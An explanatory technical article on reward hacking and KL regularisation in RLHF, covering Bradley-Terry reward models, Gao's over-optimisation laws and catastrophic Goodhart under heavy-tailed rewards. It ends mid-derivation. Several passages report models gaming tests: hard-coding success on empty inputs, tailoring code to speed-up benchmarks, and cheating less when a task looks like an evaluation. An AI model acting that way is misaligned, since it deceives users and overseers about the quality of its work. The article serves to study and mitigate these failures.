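# Fine-tuning generative models on objectives with no upper bound: reward hacking and regularisation

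## What is being optimised, and why it may have no upper bound

A generative model produces text, images or other outputs by random sampling. Given a prompt x, it assigns a probability π(y|x) to every possible output y, and each run draws one output from that distribution. A language model builds its output one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, so the probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Most image generators turn random noise into a picture over many steps, which also gives a distribution over outputs for each prompt.

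Fine-tuning changes this distribution after the main training has finished. The main training teaches a model to imitate its data, but developers usually want something more specific, such as helpful answers or pictures that match their captions. So they pick a score and adjust the model to make its outputs score higher. The model being adjusted is called the *policy*, a term from reinforcement learning. A frozen copy of the original, written π_ref, is the *reference model*, and many methods for keeping fine-tuning under control compare the two.

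The score is a *proxy reward*. It stands in for the *true reward*, a quality that nobody can measure directly at scale. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write the proxy as U = V + X, where V is the true reward and X is the error. Training that raises U may be raising V, X or both, and U alone does not show which. To check, experimenters have to approximate V with a stronger judge than the one used in training. The stronger judge's score is called the *gold reward*.

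One of the two main ways to fine-tune a generative model on an objective is reinforcement learning. The model, called the policy, generates outputs, a scoring function rates them, and an update makes the higher-scoring ones more probable. The cycle then repeats. The scoring function may be an ordinary program, such as one that runs a test suite. For qualities such as helpfulness, it is more often a *reward model*, a neural network that developers train on human judgements. Reinforcement learning with this kind of reward model is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

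The other route skips the separate reward model. Developers collect pairs of outputs, one preferred and one rejected, and train the policy directly to favour the preferred one. The best-known methods still give each output a score, called the *implicit reward*, which equals β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)), where β is a positive constant.

### Why a learned reward has no ceiling

Human annotators find it hard to give an answer 7.3 out of 10 and mean the same by it every day. They find it easier to say which of two answers is better, so most preference data consists of comparisons. To turn comparisons into scores, developers use the Bradley-Terry model, an old formula from the statistics of ranking. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, the model sets the probability that a person prefers A to

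P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The training loss for a pair in which the annotator chose A is the negative log of that probability, −log σ(gap), which equals log(1 + e^(−gap)). Here is one pair at several gaps:

| Gap r(A) − r(B) | Predicted chance that A wins | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.693 |
| 1 | 73.1% | 0.313 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.0067 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.000045 |

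The loss depends only on the gap between the two scores. Scores of 3 and 2 give exactly the same loss as scores of 1,003 and 1,002, so the zero point of a reward model is arbitrary and no particular score means "perfect". The slope of the loss with respect to the gap is −1/(1 + e^gap), which is always negative, so widening the gap always lowers the loss, though the loss never reaches zero.

The slope shrinks fast enough to limit the gap in practice. If training could adjust the gap directly, the gap would grow only with the logarithm of the number of steps, and any real run has finitely many steps. Disagreement among annotators also limits the gap. If nine people in ten prefer A on the same pair, the average loss is lowest at a gap of log 9, about 2.2, and rises if the gap widens further.

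Neither restraint puts an upper bound on the reward model's scores, though. A dataset with one label per pair can't record disagreement about that pair. Even where every gap settles at 2.2, the gaps add up. In a chain of eleven answers, each preferred to the next by nine people in ten, the top answer scores 22 points above the bottom one. More important, the loss doesn't directly constrain the scores of outputs that appear in no pair. The network scores these by extrapolation, and reinforcement learning searches through such outputs.

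The two stages of training use the score differently. The first uses it only to predict which output wins a comparison. Against an alternative that scores 0, an output that scores 5 wins 99.3% of the time and one that scores 6 wins 99.8%, so the extra point adds almost no information about human preference. In the second stage, reinforcement learning maximises the average score, so the step from 5 to 6 raises the objective as much as the step from 0 to 1.

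### Other objectives without an upper bound

Reward-model scores are the standard case, but several other objectives share the property.

- The preference margin, in direct training on pairs, is the implicit reward of the preferred output minus that of the rejected one. It contains the log of the rejected output's probability, so pushing that probability towards zero sends the margin to infinity, whatever happens to the preferred output.
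- A negated training loss depends on which loss. A developer who wants a model to forget a passage may train it to *raise* its loss on that passage, −log π(passage), and this grows without limit as the probability shrinks. An agent that earns minus the loss of a model it is training has a ceiling at zero if the data are tokens. It has none if the data are continuous, because a probability density can be as high as one likes.
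- Speed-up is the old running time divided by the new one. It has no maximum as the measured time approaches zero.
- Profit has no natural maximum either, and its unit is arbitrary, which makes it hard to say what a "large" reward would be.

The first of these, at least, is not literally unbounded. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a limit of 1,000 tokens per answer can write about 10^4,699 different answers of full length. That number is finite, so one of those answers has the highest score. Kwa and colleagues study *heavy-tailed* rewards, whose extreme values become rare more slowly than any exponential rate. They acknowledge in a footnote that a distribution over a finite set cannot strictly be heavy-tailed, and they call a reward "effectively heavy-tailed" if it takes large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution describes it well over the range it covers.

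An objective is *effectively unbounded* when its maximum lies beyond anything that training will reach, or so far above the scores of good outputs that it makes no difference. Suppose good answers score around 5 and the highest-scoring string of tokens, which nobody has ever seen, scores 10,000. Training then pushes the score up at 5, 10 and 50 just as it would if there were no maximum. A theorem's claim that reward goes to infinity is still false on a finite set of outputs, and has to be read as a claim about the range of scores that training explores.

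Pass/fail rewards have an upper bound. If an output earns 1 for passing a test suite and 0 otherwise, the average reward is the pass rate, which cannot exceed 1. A policy that always passes cannot increase its reward further. A fraudulent pass earns no more than an honest one, but fraudulent passes still happen. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), an overview from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), reprints reasoning that OpenAI models wrote during training. In one excerpt, the model writes that the tests only call the main function and check what it returns, and settles on returning success immediately whenever the input is empty.

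A bound also makes cheating harder to spot. For *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), the evaluation group METR examined runs of OpenAI's o3 model on two sets of tasks, RE-Bench and HCAST. On RE-Bench, the evaluators could look for anomalously high scores and inspect those runs by hand. This didn't work on HCAST, where all scores stop at 1 and many are pass or fail, so they had another model read the outputs and report suspicious ones. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026) cites reward-hacking rates of 30.4% on RE-Bench and 0.7% on HCAST. Open-ended scoring may not explain the whole difference, because the tasks differ in other ways too. One possible cause is that o3 could see the scoring function on RE-Bench.

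### Reward hacking and over-optimisation

NIST, the US standards agency, describes *reward hacking* as the problem in which models converge on unintended solutions that provide a high reward. In the terms used above, the policy raises U through X. In an early example, which Kwa and colleagues take from Clark and Amodei (2016), an agent that learned to play a racing video game collected a high score without completing the course.

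A more recent example is code speed-up. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Fable 5.2 model a coding task scored on how fast a function runs, with a target too high to reach easily. The model did an unusual amount of work outside the timed function and tailored its optimisations to the test cases, so the measured speed-up was larger than a user of the code would get.

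Nobody was training the model on that score at the time, but an example with invented numbers shows what such training could do. A routine takes 10 seconds. The policy first finds a better algorithm that takes 2 seconds, so the speed-up is 5, and the proxy and the true reward agree. It then moves most of the work into a wasteful, untimed set-up phase. The set-up takes 2.9 seconds and the timed part takes 0.1, so the measured speed-up rises to 100. The user now waits 3 seconds instead of 2, so the real speed-up falls from 5 to 3.3. This second stage, in which the proxy reward still rises while the true reward falls, is *over-optimisation*. With a pass/fail test set at "at least five times faster", the better algorithm would already have earned full marks, and the second step would have added no reward.

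Reward hacking rates vary widely among the newest models. According to November 2026 reports in Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, agents cheated on ordinary tasks in 0.8% of runs with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0% with Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% with Gemini 4 Hydrogen. Rates seem to have fallen sharply during the year. Luo and colleagues audited passing runs on the coding benchmark SWEBench Pro and confirmed hacking on 73% of the compared tasks for Fable 5 and 11% for its successor, Fable 5.1, and on 68% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-6 Astra.

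These figures are less reliable than they look. Luo and colleagues did not equalise the models' network access or other settings, and they call the comparison descriptive. In one of peralice's test environments, Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in 7% when the prompt mentioned that the environment was a benchmark of agent behaviour. Some of the recent fall may therefore come from models recognising tests, although peralice calls the result very tentative. Teammates' behaviour also affects how often agents cheat. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, and 33% cheated in the first round, compared with 94% of agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted.

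### Measuring the distance from the reference model

The usual defence against reward hacking relies on reward models tending to make only small errors on outputs that resemble those of the original model, since they learn from such outputs. Kwa and colleagues cite Gao and colleagues (2023), who introduced the idea of over-optimisation for reward models, in which the policy's true performance begins to decline when it moves too far from its starting point. Preventing this requires a way to measure how far the policy has moved.

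The standard choice is the *KL divergence* (after Kullback and Leibler). For a given prompt,

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π_ref(y)),

with the sum running over all outputs y. The fraction inside the logarithm is the *density ratio*, the factor by which fine-tuning has made an output more or less likely. The KL divergence is the average of its logarithm over the policy's own outputs. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat.

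Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, a short one and a long one, and the reference model gives each half the time. After fine-tuning, the policy gives the long answer 90% of the time. The long answer contributes 0.9 × log(0.9/0.5) = 0.529, and the short one contributes 0.1 × log(0.1/0.5) = −0.161, for a KL divergence of 0.368 nats. Swapping the two models gives 0.511 nats, so the order of the models matters.

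If the policy gave the long answer every time, the divergence would be log 2, or 0.693 nats. In general, when a policy puts all its probability on a single output, the divergence is the log of one over that output's reference probability. This is 13.8 nats for an output that the reference model produces once in a million attempts, and infinite for one that it never produces.

Training maximises the average proxy reward minus β times the KL divergence, where the constant β is the *penalty coefficient*. The best policy under this objective, where one exists, is the reference distribution reweighted by exp(reward/β). With β at 0.1, always producing the one-in-a-million output incurs a penalty of 1.38 points. If the reward model scores that output more than 1.38 points above the reference model's average, always producing it scores higher on this objective than leaving the policy unchanged, however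 bad the output really is.

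## The KL penalty: what it does and how to set its strength

For a single prompt, the penalised objective is

J(π) = E[r(y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where r is the proxy reward and the average E runs over the policy's own outputs. Training code often folds the penalty into the reward, so that each output earns r(y) − β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)). An output that fine-tuning has made a thousand times more likely then loses 6.9β points, because log 1,000 is about 6.9.

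### The best policy is an exponential tilt

The policy that maximises J has a simple formula, and deriving it takes four steps.

1. Put both terms under one sum and take out −β. This gives J(π) = −β Σ π(y) [log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) − r(y)/β].
2. Since r(y)/β is the log of exp(r(y)/β), the bracket equals the log of a single fraction, with π(y) on top and π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) underneath.
3. The lower part of that fraction doesn't sum to 1 over all outputs, so it isn't yet a probability distribution. Call its sum Z and define π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β)/Z, which does sum to 1. The objective becomes J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*).
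4. The first term doesn't depend on the policy. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. So J is highest at π = π* and nowhere else.

This π* is the *exponential tilt* of the reference model. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026) point out in *How to post-train on a surrogate* that it is the ideal solution for both the usual form of RLHF and the best-known method of training directly on preference pairs.

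The formula is easier to read as odds. For any two outputs A and B,

π*(A)/π*(B) = π_ref(A)/π_ref(B) × exp((r(A) − r(B))/β).

Only the difference between the scores matters, so the arbitrary zero point of a Bradley-Terry reward model has no effect. In such a model, exp(r(A) − r(B)) is the predicted odds that a person prefers A to B. At β = 1, the tilt multiplies the reference model's odds by those predicted odds. If nine people in ten prefer A, the odds of A relative to B become nine times as high. At β = 0.1, the same preference multiplies the odds by 9^10, or about 3.5 billion, which turns a clear but ordinary preference into near-certainty.

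All of this requires Z to be finite, which heavy-tailed rewards can prevent.

### Where the penalty came from

In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) took their objective from KL control, a branch of control theory in which an agent maximises reward while staying close to a prior policy. They used a trained sequence model as the prior and maximised *reward/c* minus the KL divergence from the prior, where the constant *c* is equivalent to β.

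Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied the KL penalty to GPT-2 (774 million parameters), using a reward model trained on human comparisons. They wanted the penalty to keep the policy in the range where the reward model was valid. They also relied on it to keep the text coherent and on topic, because people judged only the style. Without the penalty, training for positive sentiment produced strings such as "flowed instantly easily easily easily!"

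A bug in the same project showed the limits of this protection. A code change flipped the sign of both the reward and the KL penalty, so training pushed towards negative sentiment while still keeping the model close to natural language. The labellers had instructions to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the model soon responded to every prompt with fluent, sexually explicit text. A KL penalty preserves qualities of the reference model such as fluency, but it does not measure whether a fluent text is good.

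Ziegler and colleagues also found that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL divergences, which made them hard to compare. For some experiments they therefore fixed the divergence and let β vary. After each batch, the controller computes the relative error and adjusts β:

e = clip((KL − target)/target, −0.2, 0.2)

β ← β × (1 + 0.1e)

The clip function replaces any value outside the range with the nearest endpoint. If the target is 10 nats and the policy is at 12, e is 0.2 and β rises by 2%. This is the controller's largest step, so doubling β takes at least 35 updates. The targets were 10 nats for positive sentiment and 6 nats for vivid description. For summaries, the team went back to a fixed β of 0.1 for news articles and 0.03 for Reddit posts.

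In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) interpret training with the penalty as approximating a Bayesian posterior distribution. Bayes' rule multiplies a prior by the likelihood of the evidence and rescales the product to sum to 1. The exponential tilt has the same form, with the reference model as the prior and exp(reward/β) as the likelihood.

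On this view, the penalty would be necessary even if the reward were flawless. Plain reward maximisation puts all the probability on the single highest-scoring output, but a language model should produce varied text. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse and treat it as a separate problem from reward hacking. They also distinguish choosing the wrong target distribution from approximating the right one badly. Over-optimisation is mainly the first kind of failure, because a faulty reward defines the wrong target, however accurately the model approximates it.

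The Bayesian interpretation applies less well to rewards with no upper bound. The derivation requires exp(reward) to be a probability, so the reward can never exceed zero. Subtracting a constant from a bounded reward can meet this condition without changing the tilt, but no constant is large enough for a reward with no upper bound. The tilt may still exist in that case, but exp(reward) is no longer a probability. Korbak and colleagues also concede that their view offers limited guidance on choosing settings such as β.

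### What a KL budget buys when rewards are normal

Suppose the scores of the reference model's outputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The density at score u is proportional to exp(−u²/2), and the tilt multiplies it by exp(u/β). Completing the square gives

−u²/2 + u/β = −(u − 1/β)²/2 + 1/(2β²),

so the new distribution is also normal, with variance 1 and mean 1/β. The log of the density ratio is u/β − 1/(2β²). Averaged over the new distribution, this comes to 1/β² − 1/(2β²), so the KL divergence is 1/(2β²) nats.

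| β | Gain in average reward | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 12.5 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 50 |

In every row the gain equals √(2·KL), so doubling the gain requires four times the divergence. Although the reward has no upper bound here, any finite limit on the KL also limits the gain. This is because very high scores become rare so quickly that each equal increase in gain requires more additional KL than the last.

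*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proves that no other policy gains more reward from the same KL budget, in a model where every response has an independent normal reward with standard deviation σ. With a budget of K nats, the gain is at most K/t + tσ²/2 for every positive number t. Minimising this bound over t gives a limit of σ√(2K).

The formula also matches an observation that Korbak and colleagues list as unexplained. Bai and colleagues found in 2022 that average reward rises roughly linearly with √KL throughout RLHF training. The normal case gives this relation between finished policies trained with different values of β, but it doesn't explain why the same relation holds during a single run.

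Suppose the proxy is U = V + X, where the true reward V and the error X are independent and normal. Since exp(U/β) is exp(V/β) times exp(X/β), the tilt shifts V and X separately, each in proportion to its variance. The true reward's share of the proxy gain is therefore Var(V)/(Var(V) + Var(X)). If the proxy has variance 1 and error accounts for a quarter of it, a KL divergence of 2 nats gives a proxy gain of 2 and a true gain of 1.5.

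Error wastes part of the budget in this model, but over-optimisation never happens, because the true reward keeps rising for as long as the proxy does.

### Gao's measurements

Real reward models behave worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first careful measurement of how much worse in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human judgements to trace whole curves would have cost too much, so they replaced the human judges with a reward model with 6 billion parameters, whose score they called the gold reward. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the answer with the higher gold score as preferred. They held back a tenth of the pairs and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest.

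The policies were GPT-3 models already trained on human demonstrations, most with 1.2 billion parameters and some with 6 billion. The team optimised them against the proxies using either proximal policy optimisation (PPO) or best-of-n. PPO is a reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how far each update moves the policy. The main PPO runs had no KL penalty. Best-of-n draws n answers from the unchanged model and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

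One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Of 10 answers, the one with the highest score from a small proxy was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The highest-scoring of 100 was a sentence about a tornado full of sharp debris, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Single prompts are noisy, and the highest-scoring of 30,000 was a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55. Averaged over many prompts, though, the gold score rose and then fell as the proxy score kept rising.

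Writing d for √KL, Gao and colleagues fitted the average gold score with two curves:

- best-of-n: R = d(a − b·d)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b·log d)

The original policy is at zero on this scale. The constants a and b depend on the method and the proxy. The team chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats). The reinforcement learning formula can't be right very near the original policy, because its slope there is infinite.

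On these curves, the gain from best-of-n peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. The gain from reinforcement learning peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1) and returns to zero at e times that distance, or about 7.4 times the KL divergence. A run that goes moderately past its peak therefore loses part of its gain, and the policy becomes worse than the original only if the run continues past the zero point.

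Larger proxy reward models did better, and b fell smoothly as their size increased. More comparisons also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 were hardly better than chance. The 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimisation than the smaller one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

Reinforcement learning also reached a far higher KL than best-of-n for a similar amount of optimisation. A KL of 10 nats may therefore mean much more optimisation with best-of-n than with PPO, so a KL budget tuned for one method doesn't carry over to the other.

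### Why the true reward falls

Normally distributed errors can't make the true reward fall, so Gao and colleagues conclude that something else must be involved. They mainly suspect outputs unlike any in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may keep rewarding length past the point where it helps.

In a simplified model from Dandapanthula and colleagues, a good output has a true reward of 0 and a bad one −1, but the judge scores good outputs at 0 and bad ones at +1. If the reference model writes a bad output once in a thousand attempts, the judge's mean squared error on ordinary samples is only 0.004, which looks excellent. A check of 500 outputs would more often than not contain no bad output.

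The tilt formula gives the share of bad outputs after training as 0.7% at β = 0.5, 13% at β = 0.2, and 96% at β = 0.1. At β = 0.1, the judge's average score rises from 0.001 to 0.96 while the true reward falls from −0.001 to −0.96. This shift corresponds to a KL divergence of 6.4 nats, less than the 10-nat target that Ziegler and colleagues set for sentiment. A modest KL budget therefore doesn't guarantee protection against reward hacking by itself. It protects against errors on outputs that are rare enough for their score, and the bad outputs here, at one in a thousand before training, are too common.

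### Is the penalty better than stopping early?

Gao and colleagues also ran PPO with several penalty strengths, using a policy and a proxy of 1.2 billion parameters each. At a given KL divergence, the penalty raised the proxy score but made no measurable difference to the gold score. Runs with a strong penalty settled at a lower divergence on the same gold-score curve, so the penalty had the same effect on true quality as stopping an unpenalised run early.

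They warn that this could be particularly sensitive to training settings. PPO limits how far each policy moves from a recent one, which also slows the drift from the reference model. An algorithm without this limit might benefit more from an explicit penalty.

Gao's result raises a question for the theory, because nothing ensures that an unpenalised run stopped at 10 nats produces the exponential tilt. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), which considers whether RLHF acts like conditioning the original model on some evidence, treats early stopping as an implicit form of KL regularisation. It takes the result as a sign that the difference between early stopping and an explicit penalty may not matter much in practice. That is a reasonable guess, but two policies with similar gold scores may still write different things.

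OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced InstructGPT, reports human ratings of models trained with different values of β. Both 0 and 2 gave poor results, and the best values were around 0.01 and 0.02. The poor result at 0 can be reconciled with Gao's finding if the run without a penalty trained past its peak, because early stopping can replace the penalty only if training stops in time.

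Later experiments mostly confirm that a penalty can prevent over-optimisation, but that it also reduces performance. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, repeated Gao's design with open models, using a 1.4-billion-parameter policy and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. They also mislabelled a quarter of the comparisons to imitate disagreement among annotators. With a single noisy proxy, the penalty needed β = 0.2 to eliminate over-optimisation, and the final gold score fell noticeably. When they trained five proxies and used the lowest of their scores, β = 0.01 was enough and barely reduced the gold score, so making the reward more reliable helped more than strengthening the penalty.

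*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) offers an explanation. The region where a reward model predicts well extends further from the reference model in some directions than in others. A limit on distance has to be tight enough for the worst direction, so it blocks safe progress in the rest. In the paper's gold-reward test, KL penalties of several strengths failed at distances where a method that models the reliable region directly still worked.

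*Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner* (Ma, Pu and colleagues, 2026) reports the same trade-off in PPO training of a 3-billion-parameter model on dialogue and code. With a fixed penalty, the KL divergence levelled off early and the reward stopped improving. With no constraint, the reward rose for a while and then collapsed. These curves show the training reward, so we can't tell from them whether true quality had started to fall earlier.

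Gao's curves have also appeared outside reinforcement learning. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) fitted Gao's reinforcement learning formula to models trained directly on preference pairs, using GPT-4's judgements in place of a gold reward, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. The formula's error was half that of a quadratic in KL but about the same as that of a quadratic in √KL, so the curve's rise and fall are better established than the formula's logarithmic term.

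### Choosing a fixed β, a target or a cap

A fixed β subtracts β points of reward for each nat of divergence, so at the optimum one more nat would raise the reward by exactly β points. A run at β = 0.1 should therefore settle where further movement earns less than 0.1 points per nat. The final divergence depends on the reward model and, in practice, also on the random seed.

A KL target instead fixes the distance and adjusts β to reach it, which makes runs easier to compare. But the controller lowers β whenever the policy is short of the target, even if optimising the reward further would no longer improve the model, so the target needs a good justification.

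With a hard cap, the developer trains with little or no penalty and stops at a chosen KL divergence. Gao's result supports this for PPO. Without a penalty, KL grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so the second half of a run adds about three quarters of the final divergence. Checkpoints should be closer together towards the end, or the peak may fall between two of them.

Published choices of β are fairly improvised. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (OpenAI, 2021) reports choosing β "in an ad-hoc way" to reach a KL range considered reasonable, with β = 0.02 for most runs. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) reports that β = 0.5 could make training collapse, and that too large a penalty dominates the later stages of training and stops the reward from growing.

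A sensible sweep covers this range in multiplicative steps, for example 0.01, 0.03, 0.1 and 0.3, and records the KL divergence, the proxy reward and a gold or human score at regular checkpoints in each run. The gold or human score can then be plotted against √KL. If the curves for different β coincide, as they did for Gao and colleagues, the penalty only slows the policy's movement away from the reference model, and the choice that matters is when to stop training. A β that gives a higher gold or human score at the same divergence is worth keeping.

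If the reward is normally distributed under the reference model with standard deviation σ, a starting value of β for reaching K nats is about σ/√(2K). For σ = 1 and 8 nats, this gives 0.25. The popular values of 0.01 and 0.02 would correspond to 5,000 and 1,250 nats, whereas most of Coste's PPO runs stayed below 150. Rewards are surely not normal that far out, but the mismatch is large enough to suggest that many runs with a small β end long before they reach the optimum. Ziegler and colleagues saw this in a small test where they could estimate the optimum. After 2 million samples, the policy was still well short of it, and longer training closed most of the gap. The length of a run therefore also affects the strength of regularisation, so reporting β alone isn't enough.

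The KL budget should also depend on how much preference data the reward model was trained on. Aouad and colleagues prove that, in their theoretical model, the achievable gain stops growing once the budget passes roughly the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Their upper and lower bounds imply that ten times as much data justifies raising the budget by between 1.2 and 2.3 nats. In their experiments, which used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, the best achievable gold score rose very slowly with more data, in line with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. But they used best-of-n and reweighted samples, not trained policies. The slow growth probably carries over to PPO, but the number of nats probably doesn't, because PPO uses KL much less efficiently.

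### How a rescaled reward changes β

The tilt depends on β only through the ratio r/β, so multiplying every reward by 3 has the same effect as dividing β by 3, even though the value of β in the configuration file stays the same. If rewards are normally distributed, the KL divergence grows with the square of the reward scale, so a run meant to reach 2 nats would reach 18.

The reward's scale can easily change by accident. Replacing the reward model changes it. Training the same reward model for longer may also widen the gaps between its scores, because wider gaps lower the Bradley-Terry loss on pairs it already ranks correctly. Some algorithms use a group-normalised advantage, which subtracts the average reward of a group of samples for the same prompt and divides by their standard deviation. This rescales the reward by a different amount for each prompt, so a separate KL term with a fixed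 weight becomes stronger or weaker relative to the reward. If the standard deviation is 0.1, the division magnifies the reward differences tenfold and makes the penalty ten times weaker in comparison.

Ziegler and colleagues guarded against the first problem by normalising each reward model to mean 0 and variance 1 on the reference model's outputs. Only the variance affects the tilt. Anyone who can't normalise can at least report the reward's standard deviation on those outputs next to β. A KL target avoids most of the problem, since the controller raises β when the rewards grow.

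Resetting the reference model has a similar hidden effect. Some teams train for a while, make the current policy the new reference and continue. Each completed round multiplies the distribution by exp(r/β) again, so k rounds at β have the same optimum as a single run at β/k. Five rounds at β = 0.1 therefore have the same optimum as one run at β = 0.02, but the logged divergence counts only from the last reset. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, used resets deliberately when training a model to summarise posts, and found that they improved the results. Their explanation is that resets steer training towards flatter regions, where small changes to the policy barely alter the reward and the reward model tends to be more accurate. If that is right, two procedures with the same theoretical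 optimum can produce policies of different quality. It is still worth logging the divergence from the original model as well as from the latest reference.

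## When the KL penalty fails: heavy-tailed rewards

With normally distributed rewards, any limit on the KL divergence also limits the average reward. Other rewards produce extreme scores much more often, and for some of them no KL penalty is strong enough to limit the average reward.

### Heavy and light tails

Let p(t) be the probability that an output from the reference model scores above t. Kwa and colleagues call a reward *heavy-tailed* if p(t) falls more slowly than any exponential curve, meaning that p(t) × e^(at) goes to infinity as t grows, for every positive number a. A reward is *light-tailed* if p(t) falls exponentially or faster.

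The exponential tilt divides by Z, the average of exp(r/β) over the reference model's outputs, so it exists only if Z is finite. This requires the tail of the reward distribution to shrink faster than exp(r/β) grows.

| Chance of a score above t | Tail | The tilt exists for |
|---|---|---|
| roughly e^(−t²/2) (normal) | light | every β |
| e^(−t) (exponential) | light | β above 1 |
| e^(−√t) | heavy | no β |
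| t^−3 (a power law) | heavy | no β |

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, classify tails that shrink roughly like exp(−t^θ) by their value of θ. The normal distribution has θ = 2, the exponential has θ = 1, and tails with θ below 1 are heavy. Power-law tails are heavier than any on this scale.

Profit is probably a heavy-tailed reward, since financial returns are heavy-tailed. Speed-up can be heavy-tailed too. If the measured running time is about equally likely to fall anywhere in a small range just above zero, the chance of a speed-up above t is proportional to 1/t, an even heavier tail than t^−3.

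### Unlimited reward for almost no divergence

Kwa and colleagues' central theorem is that, for any heavy-tailed reward with a finite average, some distribution can reach any target average reward, however high, while staying within any positive limit on the KL divergence, however small. They prove this by constructing such a distribution.

1. Pick a gain c and a threshold t larger than c. Raise the total probability of scoring above t to c/t, multiplying the probability of every output up there by the same factor. Scale down everything else slightly to compensate.
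2. Every output above the threshold scores more than t. Moving a probability of c/t up there therefore adds about (c/t) × t = c to the average, or more.
3. The density ratio above the threshold is (c/t)/p(t), so these outputs contribute (c/t) × log((c/t)/p(t)) to the KL divergence. This is less than (c/t) × log(1/p(t)), because c/t is below 1. The contribution of all the other outputs goes to zero.
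4. Because the tail is heavy, p(t) is eventually larger than e^(−at) for any positive a, so log(1/p(t)) is less than at. The divergence is then less than (c/t) × at = ac. Since a can be as small as we like, the divergence goes to zero as t grows, while the gain stays at c or above.

If the chance of a reward above t is t^−3 for t of at least 1, the average reward is 1.5 and the average among rewards above t is 1.5t. With c = 10, as in the table, the gain is therefore about 1.5 × 10 = 15.

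| Threshold | Chance before | Chance after | Gain in average reward | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10^−6 | 0.1 | 14.8 | 1.06 |
| 1,000 | 10^−9 | 0.01 | 15.0 | 0.15 |
| 10,000 | 10^−12 | 0.001 | 15.0 | 0.02 |
| 1,000,000 | 10^−18 | 0.00001 | 15.0 | 0.0003 |

At the threshold of 10,000, the new policy makes extreme scores a billion times more likely, but they still make up only one output in a thousand. The divergence is 0.001 × log(10^9), or 0.021, minus about 0.001 for the outputs that became slightly rarer, which leaves about 0.02 nats. With a normal reward of variance 1, that divergence would allow a gain of only 0.2, and a gain of 15 would require 112.5 nats.

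The penalised objective has no maximum at any β, so a larger β doesn't help. Even at β = 100, the penalty for a KL divergence of 0.02 nats is 2 points, far less than the gain of 15, and a higher threshold makes the penalty smaller still.

The true reward, meanwhile, hardly changes, because in the example 999 outputs in 1,000 follow almost the same distribution as before. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome *catastrophic Goodhart*, after Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The word "catastrophic" is slightly misleading, since it means that optimisation has achieved nothing, not that the policy has become worse than the original.

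The argument so far concerns the distribution of scores, but training changes the distribution of texts. Two policies with similar score distributions can write completely different texts, so the KL divergence between their text distributions could be much larger than the one between their score distributions. The construction avoids this by multiplying the probability of every text above the threshold by the same factor. This leaves the relative probabilities of texts with the same score unchanged, so the two divergences are equal. A language model can represent the new distribution because any distribution over whole texts can be written as a product of next-token probabilities.

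The extension assumes that adding a token has only one possible result and that the reward depends only on the finished text. Both assumptions hold for a model that writes an answer by itself. An agent that interacts with websites or people gets unpredictable responses, so this proof doesn't cover it.

### What light tails guarantee

For light-tailed rewards there is a reassuring counterpart, and it follows from the earlier derivation of the tilt. The penalised objective can never exceed β log Z, so for every policy

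E[r(y)] ≤ β log Z + β KL(π ‖ π_ref).

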